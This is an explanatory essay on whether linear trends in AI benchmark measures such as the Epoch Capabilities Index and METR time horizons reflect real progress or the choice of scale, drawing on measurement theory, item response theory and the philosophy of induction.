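# Whether straight-line trends in AI capability come from the choice of scale

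## How bounded test scores are turned into straight trend lines

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks give a percentage between 0 and 100. To follow progress over many years, forecasters therefore convert the percentages to a scale without those limits, such as a fitted index of ability, or they measure the length of task that a model can finish and take its logarithm. On these scales, the best models at each date have often fallen close to a straight line. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will reach a dangerous level of ability, and they treat an upward bend as a sign that progress has sped up. Both practices rely on the spacing of the scale, which depends on someone's choice of conversion rule.

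### Pass rates and saturation

A model's pass rate on a benchmark is the share of questions or tasks it gets right. Each benchmark separates models over only part of the range of ability. The research organisation Epoch AI has collected pass rates on three sets of mathematics problems that differ widely in difficulty. The easiest, GSM8K, consists of school word problems. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, got 17% of them right, and the largest got 70%. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already reached 92% in March 2023, which left later models at most eight points to gain. On OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American school competition, the same GPT-4 scored 1%, no better than Meta's much weaker Llama 3-8B. GPT-5 scored 91% on that test in August 2025, and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

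Scores flatten at both ends because a benchmark's questions cover a limited range of difficulty. Once a model solves all but the hardest few questions, further improvement can show only in those few, and once it solves them, its score can't rise. At the bottom, a model can improve a great deal before it solves its first question. Researchers call flattening at the top saturation, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach it within one to three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. At that pace, scores would go from 0 to 100 percent in a little over three years.

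The usable range of scores is often narrower than 0 to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model guessing at random gets about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Saturation makes it hard to track dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, says that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. To plan for a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its precautions change, a developer needs to know how far away the threshold is and how fast models are approaching it. Neither can be worked out from a test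 on which every recent model scores 97%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had this problem when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said it no longer reported research tasks with scores bounded between 0 and 1, because they did not separate recent generations of models. Open-ended scores still did. On a task in which a model has to make a training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5 to 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview.

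### Transforms that remove the limits

Few benchmarks have a natural open-ended score, so forecasters usually start from pass rates and transform them. A transform is a rule that converts each score to another number. It is monotone if a higher score always receives a higher number, so that the ranking of models stays the same. Statisticians commonly use three monotone transforms for a pass rate p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

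| Transform | Formula | Value at 75% | Value at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 0.33 | −1.25 |

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A pass rate of 75% means three successes for every failure, so its logit is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The probit, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on the horizontal axis of the standard bell curve (the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area to its left. The complementary log-log takes the logarithm of the failure rate, here 25%, which gives −1.39. It then drops the minus sign, because a negative number has no real logarithm, and takes the logarithm of 1.39, which is 0.33. Dropping the minus sign also makes the result rise with p.

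The logit, probit and complementary log-log all grow without limit as the pass rate approaches 100% and fall without limit as it approaches 0, so a gain from 98% to 99% raises the transformed score more than a gain from 50% to 51%, by an amount that depends on the transform. The logit and probit are symmetric around 50%, so 25% and 75% receive the same number with opposite signs. The complementary log-log stretches low scores far more than high ones. None of the three gives a finite value to a score of exactly 0 or 100%.

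Each transform also has an inverse, an S-shaped curve that turns an unbounded number back into a pass rate. The inverse of the logit is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). When modellers use such a curve to predict pass rates from an assumed ability, they call it a link function.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Transforming the scores of a single benchmark does not help once models answer every question. Ho and colleagues got round this by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The equation behind it is

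score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The left side is the expected pass rate of model m on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability, expressed as a single number, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α_b, also called the discrimination, sets how steeply the pass rate rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. It is higher for a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions. The logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

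If capability equals difficulty, the predicted pass rate is 50% for any slope. If capability exceeds difficulty by 1.1 units, the predicted pass rate is 75% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 90% on one with a slope of 2.

Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer program searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues ran this search on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The search can place weak and strong models on one scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark, because models scored on both easy and hard benchmarks help determine how far apart those benchmarks are in difficulty. The logistic link function determines how differences in pass rate become differences in capability.

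The fit does not use release dates. When Ho and colleagues later plotted the leading models by date, capability rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Scores on the public index are larger because Epoch AI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the leading models' scores have risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The scores of models without this training had risen by 6 points a year.

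Developers and researchers now use such lines to judge dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI has combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks, into a Cyber ECI. Anthropic has its own version of the general index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which includes unpublished benchmarks. It uses the AECI to watch for the point at which AI systems speed up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. Anthropic fits two straight segments to the scores of its leading models over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. In April 2026 the later slope was steeper, but Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the steeper slope to human research, and staff who had used the model heavily did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers.

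### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues built an unbounded scale in a different way. They timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way, and Kwa and colleagues found it was roughly a fifth as long.

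METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks near the horizon, rather than all being about 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

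Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which follows METR's data, gives a shorter doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and on an ordinary axis the latest models appear far above all earlier ones. Charts of the time horizon therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the distance from 5 to 10 minutes equals the distance from 5 to 10 hours. Because every doubling takes up the same height, exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. METR now warns that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

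### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether the slope of a line means anything depends on the kind of scale on the vertical axis. For example, someone without a thermometer might sort days into cold, cool, warm and hot and number them 1 to 4. This is an ordinal scale, which means that only the order of the numbers has meaning, not the gaps between them. Any other rising set of numbers, such as 1, 5, 6 and 40, would work equally well.

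Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. In Fahrenheit, the three readings are 50, 68 and 86, and the two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is a convention. Statements about ratios need a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which has one, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

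Progress is linear if capability rises by equal amounts in equal times. If capability is x₁ at the start, x₂ a year later and x₃ a year after that, linear progress means that x₃ − x₂ equals x₂ − x₁. Progress is speeding up if the second difference is larger than the first. Changing the zero or the unit of an interval scale replaces every x with ax + b, where a is positive. This multiplies both differences by a, so equal differences stay equal and the ratio between them does not change. Other monotone transforms can change that ratio. Squaring the Celsius readings 10, 20 and 30 gives 100, 400 and 900, which makes steady warming look like accelerating warming. Taking square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, which makes it look like the warming is slowing down. If temperature were measured only on an ordinal scale, all three descriptions would be equally good, and the question of whether the warming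 was steady would have no answer.

Pass rates fit awkwardly into this scheme. A model that scores 40% on a test gets twice as many answers right as one that scores 20%, but as a measure of ability, the scores show only that the first model did better. Any further claim needs an argument about how much ability a percentage point represents. Epoch AI asserts the interval property for the ECI, saying that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

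### Two shapes for the same progress

The time horizon is one of those other things. At the launch of the ECI, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues had compared their original capability scores with the time horizons of the models in both datasets. A straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon fitted well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), with each half unit of capability multiplying the horizon by about 6. The growth rates also agree, since at 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly the figure that Metavert reports from METR's own data.

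The two measures therefore rank models in much the same way and still give different accounts of how much each one added. Three models released about half a year apart show the difference:

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

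ECI rose more in the first half-year than in the second, by 8.2 points against 5.0, but the time horizon, measured in hours of human work, grew nearly seven times as much in the second. Measurement error accounts for some of this mismatch, since time horizon estimates are imprecise. Even after enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the estimate. But more precise measurements would not remove all of the mismatch, because a linear trend in ECI and an exponential trend in time horizon have different shapes.

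Forecasters can give the two trends the same shape by taking the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this when it tests both measures for a speed-up, because the logarithm makes progress in time horizons approximately linear, and it leaves the ECI unchanged. Forecasters could also leave the horizons in hours and apply an exponential to the ECI, and both trends would then curve upward. Either choice keeps the models in the same order. Does some fact about AI systems make one of these pictures of progress the right one, or does the straight line come from the choice of scale?

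## The argument that any rising curve can be made straight

A sceptic would answer that the line comes from the choice of scale. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pass rate shows which of two models is better, but not by how much.
2. If only the order of the scores has meaning, every monotone transform describes the models equally well.
3. For any series of scores that keeps rising, some monotone transform turns it into a straight line.
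4. Therefore, a straight trend on a transformed scale is a modelling decision and not evidence about AI progress.

Premise 1 is a claim about tests, and premise 2 follows from the definition of an ordinal scale. Premise 3 is a mathematical fact with a short proof. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because forecasters may not have used a straightening transform even though one exists for every series.

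### The proof

Let s(t) be the best score at time t, and suppose that it rises continuously and without a pause from a first date to a last date. It then passes through every score between its lowest and its highest exactly once, so each score y in that range has exactly one date, written s⁻¹(y). Now define the transform

g(y) = a + b·s⁻¹(y), where b is greater than 0.

Applying the transform g(y) = a + b·s⁻¹(y) to the score at time t gives g(s(t)) = a + b·s⁻¹(s(t)) = a + bt, which is a straight line. The transform is monotone because higher scores have later dates. It is the only transform that makes the curve straight, apart from the choice of a and b, which only set the zero and the unit.

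With a = 0 and b = 1, the transform simply replaces each score with the date on which the best model reached it. The vertical axis becomes a calendar, and a plot of the date against the date is always straight. Five invented scores show how this works:

| Year | Best score | Calendar scale | Doubling scale | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 1 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | 2 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 40% | 2 | 4 | −0.41 |
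| 3 | 60% | 3 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 90% | 4 | 16 | 2.20 |

The yearly gains in percentage points are 5, 25, 20 and 30. The calendar scale makes them all equal. The doubling scale keeps the models in the same order but turns the same scores into an exponential curve. The transform f(s⁻¹(y)) can produce any rising shape f(t), including a line that bends upward in year 3.

The calendar scale has no values for scores above 90%, because no model has scored that high. An analyst could extend it by giving the value 5 to a score of 92%, or to a score of 99%. Both extensions preserve the order of the scores and keep the line straight, but they give different forecasts for year 5. A transform built this way can therefore describe past scores without predicting future ones.

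The proof requires scores to keep rising. If a later model scores lower than an earlier one, it stays lower under every monotone transform. If two models released on the same day have different scores, no monotone transform can put them at the same height. Forecasters often plot only the models that set a new record. Records rise by definition, so the proof always applies to these plots.

### How the analyst chose the transform

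Premise 3 gives each series its own transform, but a single transform fixed in advance straightens very few series. The logit, for example, straightens only curves of the form σ(a + bt). In the table, the logits rise by 0.46, 1.33, 0.81 and 1.79, so an analyst who had committed to the logit would have found no straight trend.

In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher of science Norton (2012) measures how much evidence a fit provides by taking the number of data points a curve hits and subtracting the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in its formula. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope, so a line that passes through three points scores 3 − 2 = 1. Many different cubic curves pass through the same three points, and because a cubic has four parameters, each scores 3 − 4 = −1.

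Parameters in the transform count too. Suppose all five scores in a series lie on a straight line after the transform. If the analyst fixed the transform in advance, three of the five points could have fallen off the line. If the analyst tuned one number in the transform, two could have. If the analyst gave each score its own value, as the calendar scale does, none could have, so the straight line is no evidence about the models.

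Psychologists have made this mistake with real data. Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, criticised a method that Carterette and Anderson had proposed for testing whether two factors add up in people's judgements. Carterette and Anderson transformed the responses to fit the additive model as closely as possible, then tested the fit as though they had not estimated the transforms. Birnbaum constructed data with one row containing 5 and 8 and the next containing 6 and 7. No additive model can produce this pattern, because the second row is higher in the left column and lower in the right one. But the method allowed a transform to give neighbouring scores the same value. It could turn 5 and 6 into 6, and 7 and 8 into 8, which made the rows identical and the fit perfect. Repeating the experiment did not prevent this, because each repetition got its own transform.

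More often, an analyst picks from a small family of familiar transforms. One family consists of powers, such as squares and square roots, with the logarithm replacing the zeroth power. For any three rising positive scores at equal intervals, some member of this family puts them on a straight line, so the fourth score is the first that can test the trend. For scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, that member is the logarithm, and the line predicts 80% next. If the next model scores 80%, that is modest evidence for the trend. But the line predicts 160% for the model after that, so the trend could not last if the scores are pass rates, which cannot exceed 100%.

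*Simplicity as a Surrogate* (Norton, 2021) recounts an episode from astronomy that shows the difference between tuning a formula and deriving it. Newton's law of gravity, in which force falls with the square of the distance, did not fully account for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall found that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would remove the discrepancy. Because he had picked the number for that purpose, its agreement with Mercury's orbit did not test it, and the proposal did not survive later scrutiny. In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity, which has no such exponent to adjust, that the orbit should turn by an extra 43 seconds of arc per century, within the range of 40 to 50 that astronomers had measured.

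A straight line is most convincing when the analyst has a reason for the transform that does not depend on the trend. Norton gives the example of a signal that weakens with distance. If the surrounding air or water absorbs the signal, its intensity falls exponentially, and a plot of the logarithm of intensity against distance is straight. If the signal weakens because it spreads out in space, the plot is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope is −2. A physicist who knows the mechanism knows the right axes before taking a measurement, so a curved plot would show that something was wrong.

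### The default logit

Forecasters who use logits have no such reason, but they did not derive the transform from the trend either. Statisticians were using the logit long before AI benchmarks existed. The ECI, which uses the same logistic curve, leaves release dates out of its fit, so its trend over time could have been curved. To that extent, the straightness of the trend is a finding. But forecasters took the logistic curve from statistical convention, not from a theory of how AI systems improve. So when a logit trend has been straight for three years, the main reason to expect it to stay straight for a fourth is that it has been straight so far.

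Forecasters also make choices that do not appear in the formula. They could have plotted raw scores, probits or the logarithm of the error rate, and readers are more likely to see the version that came out straight. They also choose the start date and which models to include. A line with one break has four parameters (a height, two slopes and the date of the break) instead of two. A default logit is therefore best treated as a choice from a small set of scales, unless the forecaster announced it before the data came in.

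The logarithm of the time horizon is a clearer example of a choice that depends on the trend, since Epoch AI uses it to make progress approximately linear. The exponential trend can still be real, because the logarithm is one of only a few customary transforms, and tuning one number to fit dozens of models weakens the evidence only slightly. But the number of models overstates the strength of the evidence, since successive models resemble each other and any gently curved trend looks nearly straight over a short stretch. Models released after the choice provide a better test because the transform was fixed before their release.

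### One transform for two series

A single series can always be made straight, but two series usually cannot be made straight by the same transform. Suppose that g does straighten both, so that

g(s₁(t)) = a₁ + b₁t and g(s₂(t)) = a₂ + b₂t.

At time t, the second series has the transformed value a₂ + b₂t. The first series has this value at the time u for which a₁ + b₁u = a₂ + b₂t, so u = (a₂ − a₁ + b₂t)/b₁. Because g never gives the same number to two different scores, the original scores must also be equal:

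s₂(t) = s₁((a₂ − a₁ + b₂t)/b₁).

The second curve is therefore the first curve with time shifted and stretched. Conversely, if one curve is the other with time shifted and stretched, any transform that straightens one also straightens the other. The result applies only to scores that both series have passed through.

This condition can be checked without any transform, by comparing the dates at which two developers reached the same scores. Here are three invented developers:

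| Score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | month 0 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 30% | month 2 | month 10 | month 18 |
| 60% | month 6 | month 18 | month 22 |
| 80% | month 12 | month 30 | month 30 |

Developer A took 2, 4 and 6 months to move from each score to the next, and B took 4, 8 and 12. B started six months later and took twice as long at each step, so one transform straightens both lines. Developer C took 12, 4 and 8 months. A transform that straightens C's line has to place 20% and 30% three times as far apart as 30% and 60%. This bends the lines for A and B, so no monotone transform can straighten all three.

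Birnbaum recommended tests of this sort, which he called scale-free because their result is the same under every monotone transform. He also recommended a criterion called scale convergence, which limits the choice of transform by requiring that the same scale work in different tasks.

Counting parameters shows how quickly the evidence grows. Suppose m developers have each passed through the same n scores, which gives mn dates. A completely free transform has n parameters, and each developer after the first adds two more, a starting point and a speed. Subtracting these from mn leaves (m − 1)(n − 2) dates that could have been off the line. For one developer this is zero, however many scores there are. For A and B it is two, and for ten developers with five scores each it is 27.

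These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is, because developers learn from each other's research and buy similar chips, so their histories are not independent. If two developers reached every score in the same month, they would satisfy the condition automatically and add no evidence. The informative pairs are those in which one developer reached the same scores well after the other.

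An analyst can compare series from different benchmarks in the same way, provided they apply the same transform to all of them. Under the ECI's equation, if capability rises linearly as c + kt, the expected pass rate on benchmark b is σ(α_b(c + kt − D_b)). Expected pass rates on all benchmarks must then follow the same S-shaped curve over time, differing only in when they rise and how fast. Using a separate transform for each benchmark would remove this requirement and repeat Carterette and Anderson's mistake.

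A shared line is most useful for forecasting the progress of developers who are behind. If developer A has already gone from 60% to 80%, its history shows how B can be expected to do the same. But no developer has scored above 80%, so A's history gives no evidence about progress beyond that point, which is what forecasts of dangerous capabilities are about. Using several benchmarks helps a little, because models have already gone from 50% to 95% on the easier ones. That gives some evidence about the top of the curve on a harder benchmark, if both follow the same curve.

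### The same problem in philosophy

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) describes a more general form of this problem, which it calls the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition includes a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

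Scales can be grue-like too. Suppose the record scores on a test in four successive years were 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Their logits are −1, 0, 1 and 2, which form a straight line. A "bent logit" could equal the ordinary logit up to 88% and count each further unit as two. The four records lie on the same straight line on both scales, but extending the line by a year gives 95% on the ordinary logit and 92% on the bent one. Someone used to the bent scale could say that the ordinary logit is the odd one, because it counts each unit above 88% as half.

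*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes a popular answer to the riddle, which is that a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. A similar test works against the bent logit. If the record had stood at 73%, the bent logit's inventor would have put the bend there, whereas the ordinary logit would have been the same. This is a good reason to reject transforms tailored to the data, but it is no reason to prefer the logit to the probit, since neither depends on where the record stands.

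As Priest argued in *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976), a change of variables changes which curve is simplest. Preferring the simplest curve therefore doesn't settle which curve to fit. Maxwell argues more generally in *Simplicity* (2000) that a change of terminology can always make a simple theory complex or a complex one simple.

Norton shows how a change of scale can affect forecasts. He generates data from the straight line y = x, with very little noise, for values of x between 0 and 0.9. He then replaces x with z = sin⁻¹(x), the angle whose sine is x. The true relation becomes y = sin(z), which no polynomial with a finite number of terms can reproduce. The best-fitting straight line, quadratic, cubic and quartic all follow the data well between the measured points but fail immediately outside that range. A wrong scale may do little harm when filling in missing values, but it can ruin an extrapolation,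 which is what AI forecasters use trend lines for.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue that simplicity has a definite use in prediction. A curve with more parameters can always fit the existing data better, partly because it follows the noise. Akaike's criterion corrects for this by choosing the curve with the highest log L − d, where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve and d is the number of parameters. Norton explains the idea with a sample of 100 people that happens to include 57 women. The hypothesis that makes this sample most probable is that 57% of the population are women, but if the true share is 50%, that hypothesis will do worse on average over further samples.

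When a straight line and a more flexible curve fit about equally well, the result gives a reason to prefer the line for predicting new data from the same system under the same conditions. A forecast for later years needs the further assumption that the trend will continue. Norton also thinks Forster and Sober were too optimistic about how widely its lesson applies. The penalty on flexible curves follows from specific assumptions, including that the true curve is among those considered and that there is plenty of data, not from a general rule that nature is simple.

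Forster and Sober themselves saw a way to cheat, which they called the sub-family problem. Someone can fit a flexible curve, keep only the best-fitting version and enter it in the comparison as a curve with no adjustable parameters, so that it avoids the penalty. An analyst does the same thing by tuning a transform to the trend and then counting only the line's height and slope as adjustable parameters.

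In *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution* (1997), DeVito objects that their method can be used to choose between hypotheses only after someone has chosen how to conceptualise the world. DeVito calls this earlier choice the world-fitting problem. For AI trends, it is the question of which scale to use.

This objection is only partly right. If an analyst converts pass rates to logits, and converts each candidate curve and its assumed errors to match, every candidate's log-likelihood changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Researchers can therefore use Akaike's criterion on real scores to compare "straight in percentage points" with "straight in logits" as rival claims about the same pass rates. But they have to choose the candidates themselves, and the result depends on what they assume about errors. In Birnbaum's example, the same data fit a model in which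 two factors add if errors are equally large everywhere on the underlying scale, but a model in which the factors multiply if errors grow with the size of the impression.

### Where the conclusion goes too far

The claim that linearity is a modelling decision and not evidence is correct when someone builds the transform from the trend itself, but overstated when they choose it from a small family. That choice uses up some of the evidence, but the remaining data points are still evidence that the trend is straight on the chosen scale.

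A transform fixed in advance cannot make every rising curve straight. A straight line in logits predicts specific percentages. If the record rises from 27% to 50% and then 73% at yearly intervals, the line predicts 88% for the following year, and a score of 80% would count against it. Changing the scale would not make the prediction correct, because the pass rate would still be 80%. The evidence is stronger still when one transform straightens the histories of several developers who reached the same scores at different times.

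The argument does refute the inference from a straight line to a steady pace. Taking the exponential of every logit in the example gives the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, the same models improve exponentially, with the odds multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and the forecast for the following year is still 88%. Data from a second developer can't show which description is right, because if both trends are straight in logits, both are exponential in odds. Either description works for forecasting when models will reach a certain score. Anyone who claims that progress has kept a constant pace has to reject premise 1, and needs a reason to think that one step on the chosen scale represents the same amount of ability at the bottom as at the top.

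## What determines the size of one unit of ability

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI supplies such a reason. Educational testers have long faced the same question: whether a pupil who gains ten points from a low start has learned as much as one who gains ten from a high start. Their main tool is item response theory, the source of the equation behind the ECI. An item is a single test question, and its response curve gives the probability of a right answer at each level of ability. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses the pass rate in place of the probability.

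### Scores alone leave the units free

Let F_b(θ) be the response curve of benchmark b, where θ (theta) is a model's ability. Now choose any increasing function h and measure ability by h(θ) instead. To compensate, replace each curve F_b with F_b∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h and then applies the old curve. The predicted score is

F_b(h⁻¹(h(θ))) = F_b(θ),

the same as before for every model on every benchmark. Collecting more scores can't show which scale is right, because the two versions never disagree about a score.

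For example, suppose three models have abilities 0, 1 and 2, and a benchmark has difficulty 1 and a slope of 1. The logistic curve predicts pass rates of 27%, 50% and 73%. If h(θ) = 2^θ, the abilities become 1, 2 and 4, and the new curve predicts the same three pass rates. The gaps between successive models are equal on the first scale, but on the new scale the second gap is twice the first.

Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, examined six data sets from real tests. In all six, harder questions tended to have steeper curves, and transforming the ability scale removed this correlation between difficulty and steepness. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring" the original scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reports that the new scale was proportional to −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³, where θ is ability on the original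 scale. On the new scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is about 2.1 times as large as the step from −1 to 0, so a pupil who improved steadily on the original scale would improve at an increasing rate on the new one.

### What a shared curve adds

The two scales do differ in how the curves of different benchmarks compare. On the original scale, the score on a benchmark of difficulty 1 rises from 27% to 73% between abilities 0 and 2, and the score on a benchmark of difficulty 3 makes the same rise between 2 and 4. The second curve is the first shifted sideways. On the doubling scale, the first rise happens between 1 and 4 and the second between 4 and 16, so the second curve is wider and no longer a shifted copy of the first. A modeller who assumes that all curves are shifted copies of each other has to reject the doubling scale.

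This assumption can set the units even if nobody knows the shape of the curve. Here are some invented pass rates:

| Model | Hard benchmark | Medium benchmark | Easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 90% |

If the curves are sideways copies of each other, a pass rate depends only on the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. B scores 20% on the hard benchmark and A scores 20% on the medium one, so B's ability exceeds A's by the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark and B scores 50% on the medium one, so C's ability exceeds B's by the same amount. This would hold for any other percentages, as long as the same pairs of scores were equal.

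The remaining matches in the table then determine the shape of the curve. They place pass rates of 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% at equal intervals on the ability scale. On a logistic curve the gaps would be 0.81, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.81, so a logistic curve does not fit this table.

Whether the benchmarks share a curve shape is a separate question from what that shape is. Peress (2012), in *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, proved that abilities can be recovered when the shape is unknown but common to all items. If each item may have its own shape and there is only one kind of ability, the answers determine only the order of the abilities. Levine (1968), in *Transformations Which Render Curves Parallel*, had shown that, under general conditions, any two transforms that turn a set of curves into sideways copies of one another are linearly related, so they can differ only in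 their zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Whether the curves of different benchmarks have the same shape is a factual question. *Some Latent Trait Models*, by the statistician Allan Birnbaum (1968), explains that a modeller can give one item any rising curve, because that choice defines the ability scale. The curve of every other item must then be found from data.

The ECI makes a weaker assumption than sideways copies, because it gives each benchmark its own slope as well as its own difficulty. This can let an exponential scale back in. Suppose every benchmark has a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and write x = e^C for a model of capability C and d = e^D for a benchmark of difficulty D. The expected pass rate is then

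σ(C − D) = x/(x + d) = G((x − d)/d), where G(v) = (1 + v)/(2 + v).

On the exponential scale, the benchmarks therefore share the curve G, with difficulties d and slopes 1/d. Both scales satisfy the assumption that the benchmarks share one curve shape, and whether progress is linear or exponential depends only on whether we choose the logistic curve or G as that shape.

Benchmarks that differ in both slope and difficulty can rule out an exponential scale. *Transforming a Family of Curves into a Family of Curves With a Single Shape* (Levine, 1976) gives a condition under which finding a scale that gives the curves a common shape reduces to the easier problem of finding one that makes them sideways-shifted copies of each other. For equations like the ECI's, the condition fails if all slopes are equal or all curves cross at a single point. The ECI's benchmarks vary in slope, but how firmly they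 exclude an exponential scale depends on how precisely the scores determine those slopes.

### Equal steps from order alone

Physicists can check units of length by laying rods end to end, but nobody can combine abilities this way, so theorists once concluded that psychological tests could give only ordinal scales. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method that avoids this problem, called additive conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu had discovered independently. It applies when two factors, such as models and benchmarks, jointly affect an outcome, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. If that order meets certain conditions, both factors have interval scales without anyone specifying a link function.

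One condition is that the models rank the same way on every benchmark, and the benchmarks rank the same way for every model. The table above meets this condition. Another condition, double cancellation, compares scores across rows and columns. Suppose B does at least as well on the hard benchmark as A does on the medium one, and C does at least as well on the medium benchmark as B does on the easy one. Then C must do at least as well on the hard benchmark as A does on the easy one.

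The proof is a matter of addition. Write a, b and c for the three abilities and H, M and E for the difficulties of the hard, medium and easy benchmarks. The two suppositions are

b − H ≥ a − M and c − M ≥ b − E.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and M gives the conclusion, c − H ≥ a − E. The table satisfies this condition, since the premises compare 20% with 20% and 80% with 80%, and the conclusion compares 50% with 50%. If C had scored 35% on the hard benchmark, all the rankings would be the same, but double cancellation would fail. No set of sideways copies of a curve could then produce the table, whatever the curve's shape.

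The invented table gives exact answers because it contains ties. In a table without ties, each comparison gives only an inequality. For example, if B did better on the hard benchmark than A did on the medium one, B's lead over A would have to be larger than the gap in difficulty between those benchmarks, but the comparison would not show by how much. More models and benchmarks would narrow the possibilities. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite table determines the numbers, apart from their zero and unit.

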